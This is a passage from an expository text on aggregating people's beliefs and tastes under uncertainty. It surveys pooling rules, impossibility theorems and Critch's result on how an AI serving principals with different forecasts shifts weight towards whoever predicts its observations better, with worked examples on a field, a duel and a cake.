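Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, use the term *complementary ignorance* for agreement that exists only because each person lacks information that another has. In their example, someone draws a card from a deck with a single joker. Alice and Bob can jointly bet either that the card belongs to one of the four suits or that it is the joker. Both think there is a 49% chance that the card is red, a 49% chance that it is black and a 2% chance that it is the joker, so both prefer the first bet.

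Alice then learns privately that the card isn't black, and Bob learns privately that it isn't red. Each now gives the joker a probability of 2/51, or about 4%, and still wants to bet on a suit. But their information combined shows that the card is the joker, since it is neither black nor red.

The restricted Pareto rule gives the wrong answer here. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every outcome of both bets, so the rule applies. It also makes the group's belief a weighted combination of theirs, which gives the joker a 4% probability whatever the weights. The other rules in the previous section also give the wrong answer, because both people want the bet on a suit, a single shared belief could justify it, and it looks better under Alice's belief, Bob's belief and every average of the two.

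Pivato and Tchouante show that requiring the observer to share the probability too doesn't help. In their example, two people and the observer each learn something different, and all three conclude that an event is 75% likely, even though the information held by any two of them together rules the event out.

One defence of linear pooling is that the observer should average people's priors and then update on whatever their reports reveal. This correctly gives the joker a probability of 100%. Mongin and Pivato reply that the observer had already worked out from the reports which card it was, so averaging the priors contributed nothing.

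Another defence is that the rules are meant only for priors. They reply that the line between priors and later beliefs is partly a matter of convention, since a prior in one setting reflects information gained in another. Ada's forecast at the start of spring may be her prior for this year's planting, but it already reflects every summer she has spent on the field. They think it is more useful to distinguish beliefs that reveal someone's private information to an observer from beliefs that don't.

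The joker example belongs to the first group. Alice assigns zero probability to every black card and Bob to every red one, so anyone who knows their beliefs can tell what each has learned. Pivato and Tchouante therefore argue that an observer who knows enough to apply the restricted rule already knows enough to combine the private information.

This reply is weaker when evidence only shifts the odds. Suppose blight affects 1% of fields. Ada notices spots on the leaves and Ben notices a smell in the soil, and each sign is 11 times as likely in a field with blight as in one without. Either sign alone raises the odds of blight from 1:99 to 11:99, a probability of 10%. If the signs are independent both in fields with blight and in fields without it, together they raise the odds to 121:99, or 55%. But if Ada and Ben both noticed the same spots, the probability is still 10%.

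In either case both report 10%, and neither rules anything out. To interpret the reports, an AI needs to know the starting figure of 1% and whether the evidence overlaps. Ada and Ben may not spot the problem. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein report that people fail to recognise that two weak signs of a rare event amount to strong evidence for it.

One way to repair the Pareto principle is to apply it only when it is common knowledge that everyone prefers the same option. Mongin and Pivato credit this idea to Klaus Nehring and to Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi. It handles the joker case, since Alice and Bob would stop agreeing if they discussed the matter openly. But the impossibility remains. If the group also satisfies statewise dominance, its members must all have the same prior about the events that are common knowledge.

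### Pooling and updating in a different order

Linear pooling has another defect, which appears even when everyone learns the same thing. Dietrich illustrates it with a variant of the duel that has three possible states. The first man would win in state 1 because he is stronger. The second man would win in the other two, because he is stronger in state 2 and has a better weapon in state 3. Both men then learn that neither has a better weapon, which rules out state 3. The table gives the probabilities before and after they learn this, and each pooled row is the equal-weight average of the two men's probabilities at that time.

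| | State 1 before | State 2 before | State 3 before | State 1 after | State 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 85% | 5% | 10% | 94% | 6% |
| Second man | 15% | 15% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Linear pooling | 50% | 10% | 40% | 72% | 28% |
| Geometric pooling | 50% | 12% | 37% | 80% | 20% |

A group that pools linearly starts with 50% for state 1 and 10% for state 2. If it updates this pooled belief, state 1 is still five times as likely as state 2, so its probability is 83%. If the men update first and the group then averages their new beliefs, state 1 gets 72%.

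The difference changes the decision in a version where the first man gives winning a utility of 1 and dying −5, while the second, who is reckless, gives winning 1 and dying 0. With equal weights, the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does, so it favours a duel only if the first man's chance of winning is above 80%. Beforehand, the group would approve the plan "fight if it turns out that neither has a better weapon". But if it pools the men's beliefs again after learning that neither does, it will refuse to fight.

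The two orders differ because updating an average also changes the weights. The first man had given the news a probability of 90%, and the second man only 30%. Updating the group's belief therefore gives the first man three times the second man's weight, so the result is ¾ × 94% + ¼ × 50% = 83%. Averaging the new beliefs with equal weights ignores how likely each man had thought the news was.

Geometric pooling avoids the problem. It multiplies people's probabilities, each raised to the power of that person's weight, and rescales the results:

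p₀(s) = p₁(s)^w₁ × p₂(s)^w₂ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ ÷ k

The weights are non-negative and add up to one, and k makes the group's probabilities add up to one. With two people and equal weights, the formula multiplies k by the square root of the product of their probabilities. Before the news, the square roots are √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.357 for state 1 and √(0.05 × 0.15) = 0.087 for state 2. After the news, the new probabilities give 0.687 and 0.167. Either way, state 1 is about 4.1 times as likely as state 2.

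This works because updating divides each person's probabilities for the remaining states by a single number, the probability she gave to the news. When the probabilities are multiplied together, these numbers form a factor common to all the remaining states, and rescaling removes it. In the duel, state 1 has a probability of 80.5% whether the group updates before or after combining probabilities, so the group narrowly favours fighting either way.

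### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich asks which groups can follow expected utility and also update their preferences as a rational person would. He imposes three conditions:

- *Dynamic rationality*: when everyone learns the same thing, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated on that information.
- *Minimal Pareto*: if everyone has the same beliefs about everything, and everyone is indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
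- *Continuity*: small changes in people's preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

If there are at least three states and tastes stay fixed while beliefs change, a rule meets these conditions exactly when the group's taste is a weighted sum of individual tastes and its belief is a geometric pool of individual beliefs.

The part about tastes comes from Harsanyi's theorem. Dynamic rationality implies that the group's taste doesn't depend on what people believe, so we can derive it from the case where they all share the same beliefs and Minimal Pareto applies.

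For beliefs, suppose the group learns that the state is either s or t. The ratio between the group's probabilities for s and t must stay the same. Each person's belief now consists only of her own ratio between s and t, so the group's ratio can depend only on those individual ratios. Now add a third state r. For every person, and for the group, the ratio of s to r is the ratio of s to t times the ratio of t to r. The function that turns individual ratios into the group's ratio must therefore preserve multiplication. The only continuous functions that do this raise each person's ratio to a power and multiply the results, which is geometric pooling. The powers add up to one because the group must adopt any belief that all its members share. This argument needs at least three states. With only two, linear pooling also meets the conditions.

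Minimal Pareto is weaker than the restricted rule because Dietrich wants to exclude agreements that are *indirectly spurious*, where people share a belief but reach it from conflicting beliefs. In his example, everyone thinks that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some think so because they believe government advisers said it would and were right, and others because they believe the advisers denied it and were wrong. The urn example has the same structure. When both balls are white, Ada thinks the total is odd because she expects Ben drew black, and Ben thinks it is odd because he expects Ada did.

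Dietrich extends the theorem to private learning, where one person learns something and the group must update as if it had learned it too. Geometric pooling meets this requirement if everyone's belief has some weight. The urn example has four states, one for each pair of draws. If both balls are white, Ada gives 10% to "both white" and 90% to "only Ada's white", while Ben gives 10% to "both white" and 90% to "only Ben's white". Because geometric pooling multiplies probabilities, any state that either of them considers impossible gets zero, and only "both white" remains. This is the right answer, and it doesn't require a separate inference about what Ada and Ben saw.

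### The costs of geometric pooling

This success depends on how we describe the states. If the only states are "even" and "odd", Ada and Ben hold identical beliefs and geometric pooling returns 10%, just as linear pooling does. It also returns 10% for the blight unless the states describe the spots and the smell as well as the disease. In practice, people usually report a probability only for the event that matters, not for every combination of evidence that might bear on it.

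Dividing states more finely can also move the group away from a probability that everyone shares. Suppose Ada gives a wet summer 40%, a mild one 10% and a dry one 50%, while Ben gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The geometric averages are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which rescale to 22%, 22% and 56%, so the group gives a dry summer 56% although both people give it 50%. If we merged the wet and mild summers into one state, the group would also give a dry summer 50%.

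Linear pooling gives 50% either way. Dietrich doubts that this stability matters much in practice, because people's own probabilities tend to change when a finer description makes them think of new possibilities. The change from 50% to 56% may even be reasonable if Ada has evidence against a mild summer and Ben has separate evidence against a wet one, because their combined evidence counts against both alternatives to a dry summer. If they are guessing, the extra six points seem hard to justify.

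Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, disputes the requirement that pooling people's beliefs before or after updating them should give the same result. For example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain there will be a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain it is mild and Bob remains certain it is severe. Someone who hears only these new beliefs may trust the two equally, but someone who also heard the earlier ones has a reason to trust Bob more, because Alice thought an outbreak was unlikely.

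Linear pooling captures this if the group pools first and then updates, which gives a mild outbreak a probability of only 9%. Geometric pooling gives no result even at the start, because there is no state that both experts consider possible, and Dietrich's theorem excludes such cases. Yang proposes requiring pooling and updating to give the same result in either order only when the experts gave the same probability to each state that the news ruled out, because the news then provides no evidence about who predicts better. Together with conditions on unanimity and Savage's sure-thing principle, this requirement supports linear pooling.

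Yang also proves that the full requirement leads to dictatorship when the decision-maker must follow all the experts' unanimous advice. The urn example weakens that result because it shows that unanimous advice can be wrong. Still, the outbreak example is a good reason not to treat the full requirement as part of rationality. A group can also keep its plans consistent by pooling its members' beliefs linearly once and then updating the pooled belief. The weights will shift towards those who predicted the news better, and whether that is desirable depends on the purpose of the weights.

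### Forecasts and values as separate problems

The blight example supports Pivato and Tchouante's view that one theorem shouldn't determine both how to combine forecasts and how to weigh tastes. When both people report 10%, the right combined forecast could be 10%, if they saw the same spots, or 55%, if they saw different ones. But whether they saw the same spots doesn't affect how much Ben's fondness for pasture should count.

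Mongin and Pivato separate the two by distinguishing a source of uncertainty on which everyone's probabilities turn out to be the same, such as a spinner, from one on which they may differ, such as the weather. They apply the Pareto principle only when the weather is known and the spinner hasn't stopped. Given their conditions on rational preferences, the group's taste is then a weighted sum of individual tastes, and its weather forecast need not be related to any member's. If they also apply the principle when the spinner has stopped and the weather is unknown, everyone must have the same forecast as the group, and the impossibility returns.

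Pivato and Tchouante use the far-off decimal digits of the rainfall instead of assuming a trusted spinner. They call the uncertainty about these digits *almost-objective uncertainty* and show that any sufficiently rich set of states provides it. The digits can also give probabilities other than even chances. If we sort the possible rainfall values by whether the nth digit is 0, 1–2, 3–5 or 6–9, Ada's and Ben's probabilities for these four groups both approach 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% as n increases. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why we can give probabilities for a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works.

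Suppose an AI could give Ada and Ben one of four outcomes depending on the nth digit. As n grows, Ada's expected utility approaches 0.1 times her utility for the first outcome, plus 0.2 times her utility for the second, and so on. Her views about rainfall don't affect this limit, and the same is true for Ben. This is why, given minimal agreement, this Pareto condition leads to Harsanyi's conclusion about tastes without restricting the group's forecast. The condition is also weak, since it only forbids the group from settling on the opposite of a preference that everyone has settled on.

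Private information hardly affects these agreements. Suppose Ada, whose density is 2s, learns that the rainfall is above 0.5, and Ben, whose density is 2 − 2s, learns that it is below 0.6. Ada's probability for rainfall below 0.6 falls from 36% to 15%, and Ben's for rainfall above 0.5 falls from 25% to 11%. But Ada's probability that the third digit is even moves only from 49.95% to 49.97%, and Ben's from 50.05% to 50.04%. Someone could tell Ada the third digit, but each later digit would still have close to a 50% chance of being even. So, unlike in the joker example, learning different things can't create a misleading agreement of the kind the condition covers.

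In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (2022), Pivato reaches a similar result by letting information arrive over time. He applies the Pareto principle only to unanimous preferences that last as evidence builds up, which he calls "eventual" agreement. The group must again add up its members' tastes, and its beliefs need only be weakly compatible with theirs.

Under these results, the AI can use the rainfall density 3s², which the restricted rule excluded. It can also use a bad forecast, so Mongin's complaint about the *ex post* school applies here too. Mongin and Pivato claim only that their approach doesn't give a wrong answer about complementary ignorance, and they accept that it doesn't fully solve the problem.

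An observer who is free to form her own belief still has reason to ask what other people think. In the urn example, she can infer from two reports of 10% that the total is even, as long as she treats them as evidence about which balls Ada and Ben drew.

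## Groups that do not act on one probability and one utility

An AI that works for Ada and Ben could also follow every agreement between them, including spurious ones, without ranking acts by a single probability and a single utility. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, since it applies only to groups that maximise expected utility in Savage's sense. Economists have tried several weaker standards of rationality for the group, but most of them still imply a dictator.

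### When utility depends on the state

Savage assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state, but this isn't always true of individuals. In the standard counterexample, someone values money differently in states where she is alive and states where she is dead. If the AI's utility can also vary with the state, the AI can add up Ada's and Ben's expected utilities, using each person's own probabilities. The table does this for the field, with equal weights, when Ada thinks a wet summer is 60% likely and Ben thinks it is 30% likely. Each entry is Ada's probability for the state times her utility, plus Ben's probability times his.

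| Act | If wet | If dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Pasture | 4.8 | 6.2 | 11 |
| Barley | 2.7 | 10.2 | 12.9 |

The AI plants barley. Whatever the two people believe and want, it never overrules an agreement between them, because if both prefer one act to another, both terms of the sum are larger for that act. Mongin also proves the converse, that under Pareto indifference, a group that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with utility free to vary by state, must rank acts by a weighted sum of this kind.

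However, the AI no longer has a definite belief. Its 4.8 for pasture in a wet summer could be a 50% chance of something worth 9.6 or a 10% chance of something worth 48. We can change its probability of a wet summer and rescale its utilities to compensate without changing any of its choices, so those choices don't reveal how likely it thinks a wet summer is. In Mongin's view, a theory this loose removes the paradox only by giving up Bayesian rationality.

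As the earlier comparison of beans and pasture showed, the AI's taste also varies with the weather, although neither Ada's nor Ben's does. This happens only because Ben, who likes pasture more than Ada does, also thinks a dry summer more likely than she does.

The AI can still choose, and it can even put a value on information. If it could learn the weather before planting, it would plant beans in a wet summer and barley in a dry one, for a total of 7.2 + 10.2 = 17.4. A perfect forecast is therefore worth 4.5 to it, even though it has no probability of its own for the weather.

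### Pinning the beliefs down

If the group needs a belief, someone has to separate its probabilities from its utilities. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed a way to do this for individuals in 1983. In the earlier case, Ben bets as if a dry summer had a two-thirds chance, and we can't tell whether this reflects his beliefs or his utilities. We can ask how he would bet if he thought wet and dry summers equally likely. If he would still favour the dry summer two to one, his utilities explain his bets, and he actually believes the odds are even. If he would then treat the two alike, he actually thinks a dry summer is twice as likely. The method relies on people saying what they would choose if they held beliefs they don't hold, and Mongin grants that some people may find the question meaningless.

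The impossibility partly returns if the group must respect unanimity in these supposed choices as well as in real ones. Write vᵢ(s, x) for person i's utility for outcome x in state s, and set everyone's utility for one outcome to zero in each state. Respecting real preferences gives

p₀(s)v₀(s, x) = a₁p₁(s)v₁(s, x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)vₙ(s, x)

In the supposed choices everyone uses the same probabilities, which cancel, leaving

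v₀(s, x) = b₁v₁(s, x) + … + bₙvₙ(s, x)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives Σᵢ[bᵢp₀(s) − aᵢpᵢ(s)]vᵢ(s, x) = 0 for every x. If people's tastes in state s are independent, each bracket is zero, so bᵢp₀(s) = aᵢpᵢ(s). Where this holds for several states, the group must copy one member's odds between them. Under strong Pareto, all members must have the same odds between those states.

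This result is weaker than the original theorem because tastes may be independent in some states and not in others. Mongin's example is a pair of holidaymakers. In good weather, one cares whether they go rock climbing or canoeing but not whether they picnic or swim, and the other cares about the second choice but not the first. In bad weather, neither cares which of the four they do. The group must copy one person's odds between two kinds of good weather, excellent and fair, but the theorem doesn't restrict its odds between two kinds of bad weather.

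Two people have very little room for compromise. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that dropping state-independence allows a continuum of compromises, but that nearly all of them disappear once a version of the 1983 method identifies the two people's utilities. Three people may have more room. Mongin constructs a case in which each person rules out a different one of three states and thinks the other two equally likely. The group gives each state a probability of one third, which none of them believes, and still respects unanimity in both real and supposed choices because the three people's tastes are not independent in any state.

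### Groups that hold a range of probabilities

A group could also admit that it doesn't know the probabilities. In a model Truman Bewley introduced, a person holds a set of probabilities she finds plausible and prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under all of them. Otherwise she doesn't rank the two.

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) applies this model to a European climate policy. The French government thinks the chance that warming will reach 4°C under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. If the European Commission must respect every preference that the two governments share, it can use only probabilities between 40% and 50%, which both governments find plausible. More generally, the group's taste is a weighted sum of its members' tastes, and its set of probabilities must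 lie inside the overlap of the sets of all members with positive weight.

To see why, suppose the Commission also found 55% plausible. Imagine a contract that affects only France, which gains 52 units of utility if warming stays below 4°C and loses 48 if it doesn't. If the chance of reaching 4°C is p, the contract is worth 52 − 100p to France. This is positive throughout the French range, so France wants the contract, and Britain is indifferent. But at 55% the contract is worth −3, so the Commission can't endorse it. Such contracts exist because the theorem assumes that each member has a pair of outcomes that only it cares about.

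Ada's and Ben's sets each contain a single number, 60% and 30%, so they don't overlap. The AI must therefore give one of them zero weight, which again makes the other a dictator. Even when the sets overlap, a confident member has great influence. If France became certain that the figure was 45%, the Commission would have to adopt exactly 45% or ignore France, although Britain would still accept anything from 40% to 60%. Members would therefore have a reason to pretend to be certain.

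One might attribute this to treating every probability as either plausible or not. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) lets plausibility vary by degree. Each person gives every probability a penalty, which is zero for those she finds most plausible and higher for the rest. She finds one act at least as good as another if, under each probability, its expected utility falls short of the other's by no more than that probability's penalty.

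Nakamura proves that, with finitely many states, unbounded utilities and independent tastes, the group's penalty for a probability must be at least each member's penalty multiplied by that member's weight. Some probability must have zero penalty for the group, so every member with positive weight must also give it zero penalty. Suppose Ada gives zero penalty only to 60%, the figure she finds most plausible, and Ben only to 59%. Then no probability has zero penalty for both, however small their penalties for each other's figure, and the AI has to give one of them zero weight.

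Nakamura gives up much of rationality to prove this theorem. The group may decline to rank some acts, and its preferences may be intransitive. Suppose one probability has a penalty of 1, and under it act A is 0.6 worse than B and B is 0.6 worse than C. The group can find A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, but not A at least as good as C, because the total difference of 1.2 exceeds the penalty. In return, people who share a most plausible probability can differ as much as they like about the others. The group can give each probability the weighted sum of its members' penalties without ignoring anyone.

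### The price of a wider range

For groups whose members' sets of probabilities don't overlap, Danan and colleagues weaken the unanimity rule to cover only acts whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way, up to a choice of units. Agreement about these acts can't come from conflicting tastes. The group's set can then include any weighted average of probabilities that its members find plausible. For the Commission, this allows anything from 10% to 60%. The limits would be the same if the French range shrank to 10–30% and no longer overlapped with the British one.

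This rule gives up full unanimity, and a group that uses the whole range of probabilities will often be unable to decide. Suppose building a sea wall lowers utility by 3 units but prevents a loss of 10 if warming reaches 4°C, so it is worth building if the chance of that warming is above 30%. A Commission that uses probabilities of 40–50% builds the wall. One that uses 10–60% can't rank building against not building. According to *Robust Social Planning* (2025), the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues leaves policies unranked for the same reason.

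The Commission still has to act, and if it picks freely whenever it has no ranking, it can waste money. For example, it might drop its plan for the wall and later agree to build the same wall for 3.5. Neither step is worse than its alternative under every probability from 10% to 60%, but the Commission ends up paying 3.5 for a wall it could have had for 3. It can avoid this by remembering its earlier options or by choosing a complete plan at the start. Danan and colleagues show that the set of policies to which the group prefers no alternative is easy to compute. In their view, the choice among these policies depends on how cautious the policymaker wants to be.

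Caution creates a further problem if the members are also cautious and the group respects their cautious choices. Suppose persons 1 and 2 from the impossibility example both think the chance of state 1 is somewhere between 25% and 75%, and both judge an act by its lowest expected utility in that range. Act F gives x, which only person 1 wants, in state 1, and y, which only person 2 wants, in state 2. Each values F at 0.25. A fair coin toss between x and y is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer the toss. But a group that values x and y equally is indifferent between F and the toss. If the toss has a small extra chance of giving nothing, the group prefers F, though both members still prefer the toss.

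This case follows an example of what Danan, Gajdos and colleagues call *spurious hedging* in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (2014). The two people have identical beliefs, but the toss protects each against a different state. So identical beliefs aren't enough to restore Harsanyi's result when people dislike not knowing the odds.

### Counting the judgements people withhold

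Someone who holds a range of probabilities will often decline to compare two policies, and the ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply when she does. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura study a companion principle under which a group shouldn't find one policy at least as good as another if nobody in the group does.

In their example, a reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Both accept any probability for state A from 20% to 80%. At 80%, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob can't either, because he expects to gain 10 at 20%. The new principle therefore forbids the group to judge the status quo at least as good. But the reform's total is −40 in both states, so a group that weights Ann and Bob equally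 finds the status quo better under every probability.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that when members' tastes are independent, the group must take its taste from one member, even if all members share the same set of probabilities. The only exception is when everyone with a positive weight holds the same single probability.

If the principle covers only acts whose outcomes everyone values alike, it no longer forces the group to have a dictator. It still requires that, whenever we pick one plausible probability from each member, the group's set contain some weighted average of the picks. France and Britain both accept every probability between 40% and 50%, so the Commission would have to keep all of them. The common-taste rule of Danan and colleagues would have let it drop these and keep only 60%.

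Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the unrestricted principle where everyone knows the probabilities but people are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has several utility functions and ranks two lotteries only if all of them agree. No dictator appears. For each combination of members' utility functions, the group must keep some weighted sum of them, and the weights can differ between combinations. The theorem assumes only that everyone ranks some two outcomes the same way under all their utility functions. The contrast suggests that withholding judgement causes trouble when people do it because they are unsure of the facts.

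### Acts that are worse in every state

The groups with ranges of probabilities all keep statewise dominance, so they never rank an act below another that gives a worse outcome in every state. This is enough to produce the conflict. If the group weights persons 1 and 2 equally, statewise dominance requires it to choose G over F′, as before, although both people want F′. If its weights are unequal, we can replace one of the prizes with a small enough chance of x or y that the group values both prizes equally. The argument doesn't depend on the group's probabilities, so it holds whether the group has one probability, a range of them or none.

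The weighted sum of expected utilities avoids the conflict by giving up statewise dominance. In state 1 it assigns 0.8 to x and 0.2 to y, so a group that uses it has no reason to regret F′ there, as long as the group keeps those values after learning the state. Person 1's wishes then count four times as much as person 2's because she thought state 1 more likely. That is a strange reason to give her more influence, though both people preferred this arrangement beforehand.

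The compromise that Ceron and Vergopoulos propose binds the group only where unanimity and statewise dominance agree. They combine this with completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and with some technical conditions, and derive the following value for an act f:

V₀(f) = γ × [α₁E₁(f) + … + αₙEₙ(f)] + (1 − γ) × E₀(f)

Here Eᵢ(f) is person i's expected utility, and the weights αᵢ add up to one. E₀(f) is the expected utility the group calculates from its own forecast, using the weighted sum of its members' tastes if γ is above zero. The number γ lies between 0 and 1. The group always follows unanimity when γ is 1 and always respects statewise dominance when γ is 0. In effect, the decision-maker joins the group as an extra member with her own forecast, which need not resemble anyone else's.

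Ceron and Vergopoulos want a rule that forbids the duel but lets the father pay for both three-year degrees. Suppose each duellist gives himself an 85% chance of winning. With equal weights on the two men, the duel is worth 0.1 by their own forecasts and −2 whoever wins, so the group forbids it if γ, the weight on the value by people's own forecasts, is below 20/21. The eight-year option is worth 8/3 by the children's forecasts and 4 whoever does better in the test, while the two shorter degrees are worth 3, so the group chooses the shorter degrees if γ is above 3/4. Any γ between 3/4 and 20/21 therefore gives both verdicts.

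This range depends on how confident the duellists are. If each gives himself a 95% chance, the duel is worth 0.7 by their forecasts, and the group forbids it only if γ is below 20/27, or about 0.74. At that level of confidence, no value of γ gives both verdicts. With γ at 0.9, the group would forbid a duel between men who are each 85% sure of winning but approve one between men who are each 95% sure, although at least one man in the second pair is even more badly mistaken.

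## One AI policy for principals who disagree about the facts

An AI that works for Ada and Ben will usually make a series of choices. It plants a crop, watches the summer and plants again, and they can agree in advance how it should react to what it sees. The AI can respect all their agreements by following a rule from the previous section, which adds up each person's expected utility using that person's own probabilities. Under this rule, whenever the AI observes something that Ada expected more than Ben did, it must then give more weight to what Ada wants.

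Andrew Critch derived this result at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2017) as a result in the theory of conflict resolution. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two nations that must either deploy one very powerful AI together or build rival systems. If they can't agree on what a shared system should do, they may race each other, which leaves less time to make either system safe. A couple buying a household robot have the same problem on a smaller scale.

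### What the principals choose

In Critch's model, a machine acts for a fixed number of steps. At each step it makes an observation and then takes an action, which may change the world. Each of the two principals has their own probabilities for how the world will respond and what the machine will observe, and their own utilities for the outcomes. Before the machine starts, the principals choose a *policy*, a rule that specifies its action after every possible history. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make both principals better off, each judging by their own beliefs.

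The model also assumes that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch calls this assumption critical. If Alice knew that Bob had seen something she hadn't, she would treat his belief as evidence, as the people in the urn and joker examples would have if they had talked. She might accept less control over the machine in exchange for his information. Critch's result applies when the two have finished exchanging information and still hold different beliefs.

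### The hidden coin

We can draw each policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The machine can also choose between two policies at random at the start and stick to its choice, so every point on the line between two available points is available too. The points therefore fill a convex polygon. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when its point lies on the upper-right boundary, where a straight line can touch the polygon without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives two weights, neither of them negative, which we can scale to add up to one. So a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some such weights, it maximises

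w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

Here E₁[U₁] is Alice's expected utility by her own beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is Bob's by his.

Suppose a coin lands on "Alice" with probability w₁ and on "Bob" with probability w₂. Whichever person it lands on, the world works as that person believes, and only that person's utility counts. The machine doesn't observe the result. Its expected utility is then exactly the weighted sum above, so serving two people who disagree is the same problem as serving one person without knowing which one the coin picked.

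The machine can solve that problem in the usual way, by learning from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the coin landed on Alice is proportional to w₁ times the probability that Alice gave to the observations so far. After any history, it therefore picks the action that maximises

w₁P₁(observations)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(observations)E₂[U₂]

The expectations now take the history into account and assume the machine will keep choosing this way. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to the observations, given the machine's actions, so neither of them gains influence by predicting what the machine will do.

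Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it follows this formula for some pair of starting weights, and the result extends to any number of principals. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the relative weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

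Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects only 20, so both prefer the first policy.

With equal starting weights, the formula produces this policy. When the robot sees red, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it in half is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving Bob the whole cake is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. Other starting weights produce four other policies.

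| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

A robot whose weights never change can't give both people 27. If Alice's weight is below one third, it always gives Bob the whole cake. If her weight is between one third and two thirds, it always cuts the cake in half, and if her weight is higher, it always gives her the whole cake. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could let the colour decide, but Alice would never get more than half. Likewise, Bob would never get more than half if Alice's weight were exactly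 two thirds.

Alice and Bob want to bet the whole cake only if each is more than two thirds sure of their colour. If each were only 60% sure, the weights would move from 50:50 to 60:40, and the robot would cut the cake in half whatever it saw.

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compare the cake's colour to a trivia question in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a shorter version of the paper. If Alice and Bob bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, his birth year starts to matter to whoever holds the money. A shared AI settles bets like this whenever its principals predict its observations differently, even if nobody has mentioned a bet.

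### Judging the bet by the earlier rules

With equal weights, the bet gives a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, and halving the cake gives 40. The bet also fails no-betting Pareto. If p is the probability of red, Alice prefers the bet only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above two thirds. Bob prefers it only if p is below one third, so no shared probability would lead both to prefer it. The belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues also ranks halving the cake above the bet, just as it ranked leaving the pillow intact above cutting it open.

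Pivato's rule for preferences that last as evidence builds up doesn't support the bet either. Once the robot sees red, Alice still wants it to follow the policy but Bob doesn't, so their agreement ends with the first piece of evidence. Economists who follow Mongin would say that Alice and Bob's agreement alone gives the robot no reason to prefer the bet.

### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem

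Critch's robot respects every preference its principals share without adopting all the preferences of either one. Mongin's theorem doesn't rule this out because the robot's utility, like the weighted sum in the previous section, is state-dependent. Giving Alice the cake is worth 30 to the robot if the coin landed on her and nothing if it landed on Bob.

The coin doesn't exist, and neither Alice nor Bob thinks it does. If we describe the robot without it, the robot's preferences depend on the colour of the cake. After seeing a red cake, it values a cake for Alice nine times as highly as a cake for Bob, and after seeing a green one, it does the opposite. The robot also violates statewise dominance, at least if we judge outcomes by its starting weights, because halving the cake would be better in both states.

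The robot's forecast of the colour is a linear pool of Alice's and Bob's forecasts. As in the three-state duel, updating the pool moves weight towards whoever predicted the evidence better. Here the shift also gives that person's wishes more weight, because the coin ties each person's belief to their own taste.

### Losing influence by predicting badly

Suppose the AI plants the field every year for several years. Ada thinks each summer has a 60% chance of being wet, Ben thinks 30%, and neither changes their mind whatever the weather does. Every wet summer then doubles Ada's weight relative to Ben's, and every dry one multiplies it by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If they start with equal weights, the AI plants barley, as before. After two wet summers it still plants barley, which scores 26.1 against 26 for pasture and 25.2 for beans. After a third, Ada has eight times Ben's weight and the AI plants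 beans, which score 49.2 against 46 for pasture.

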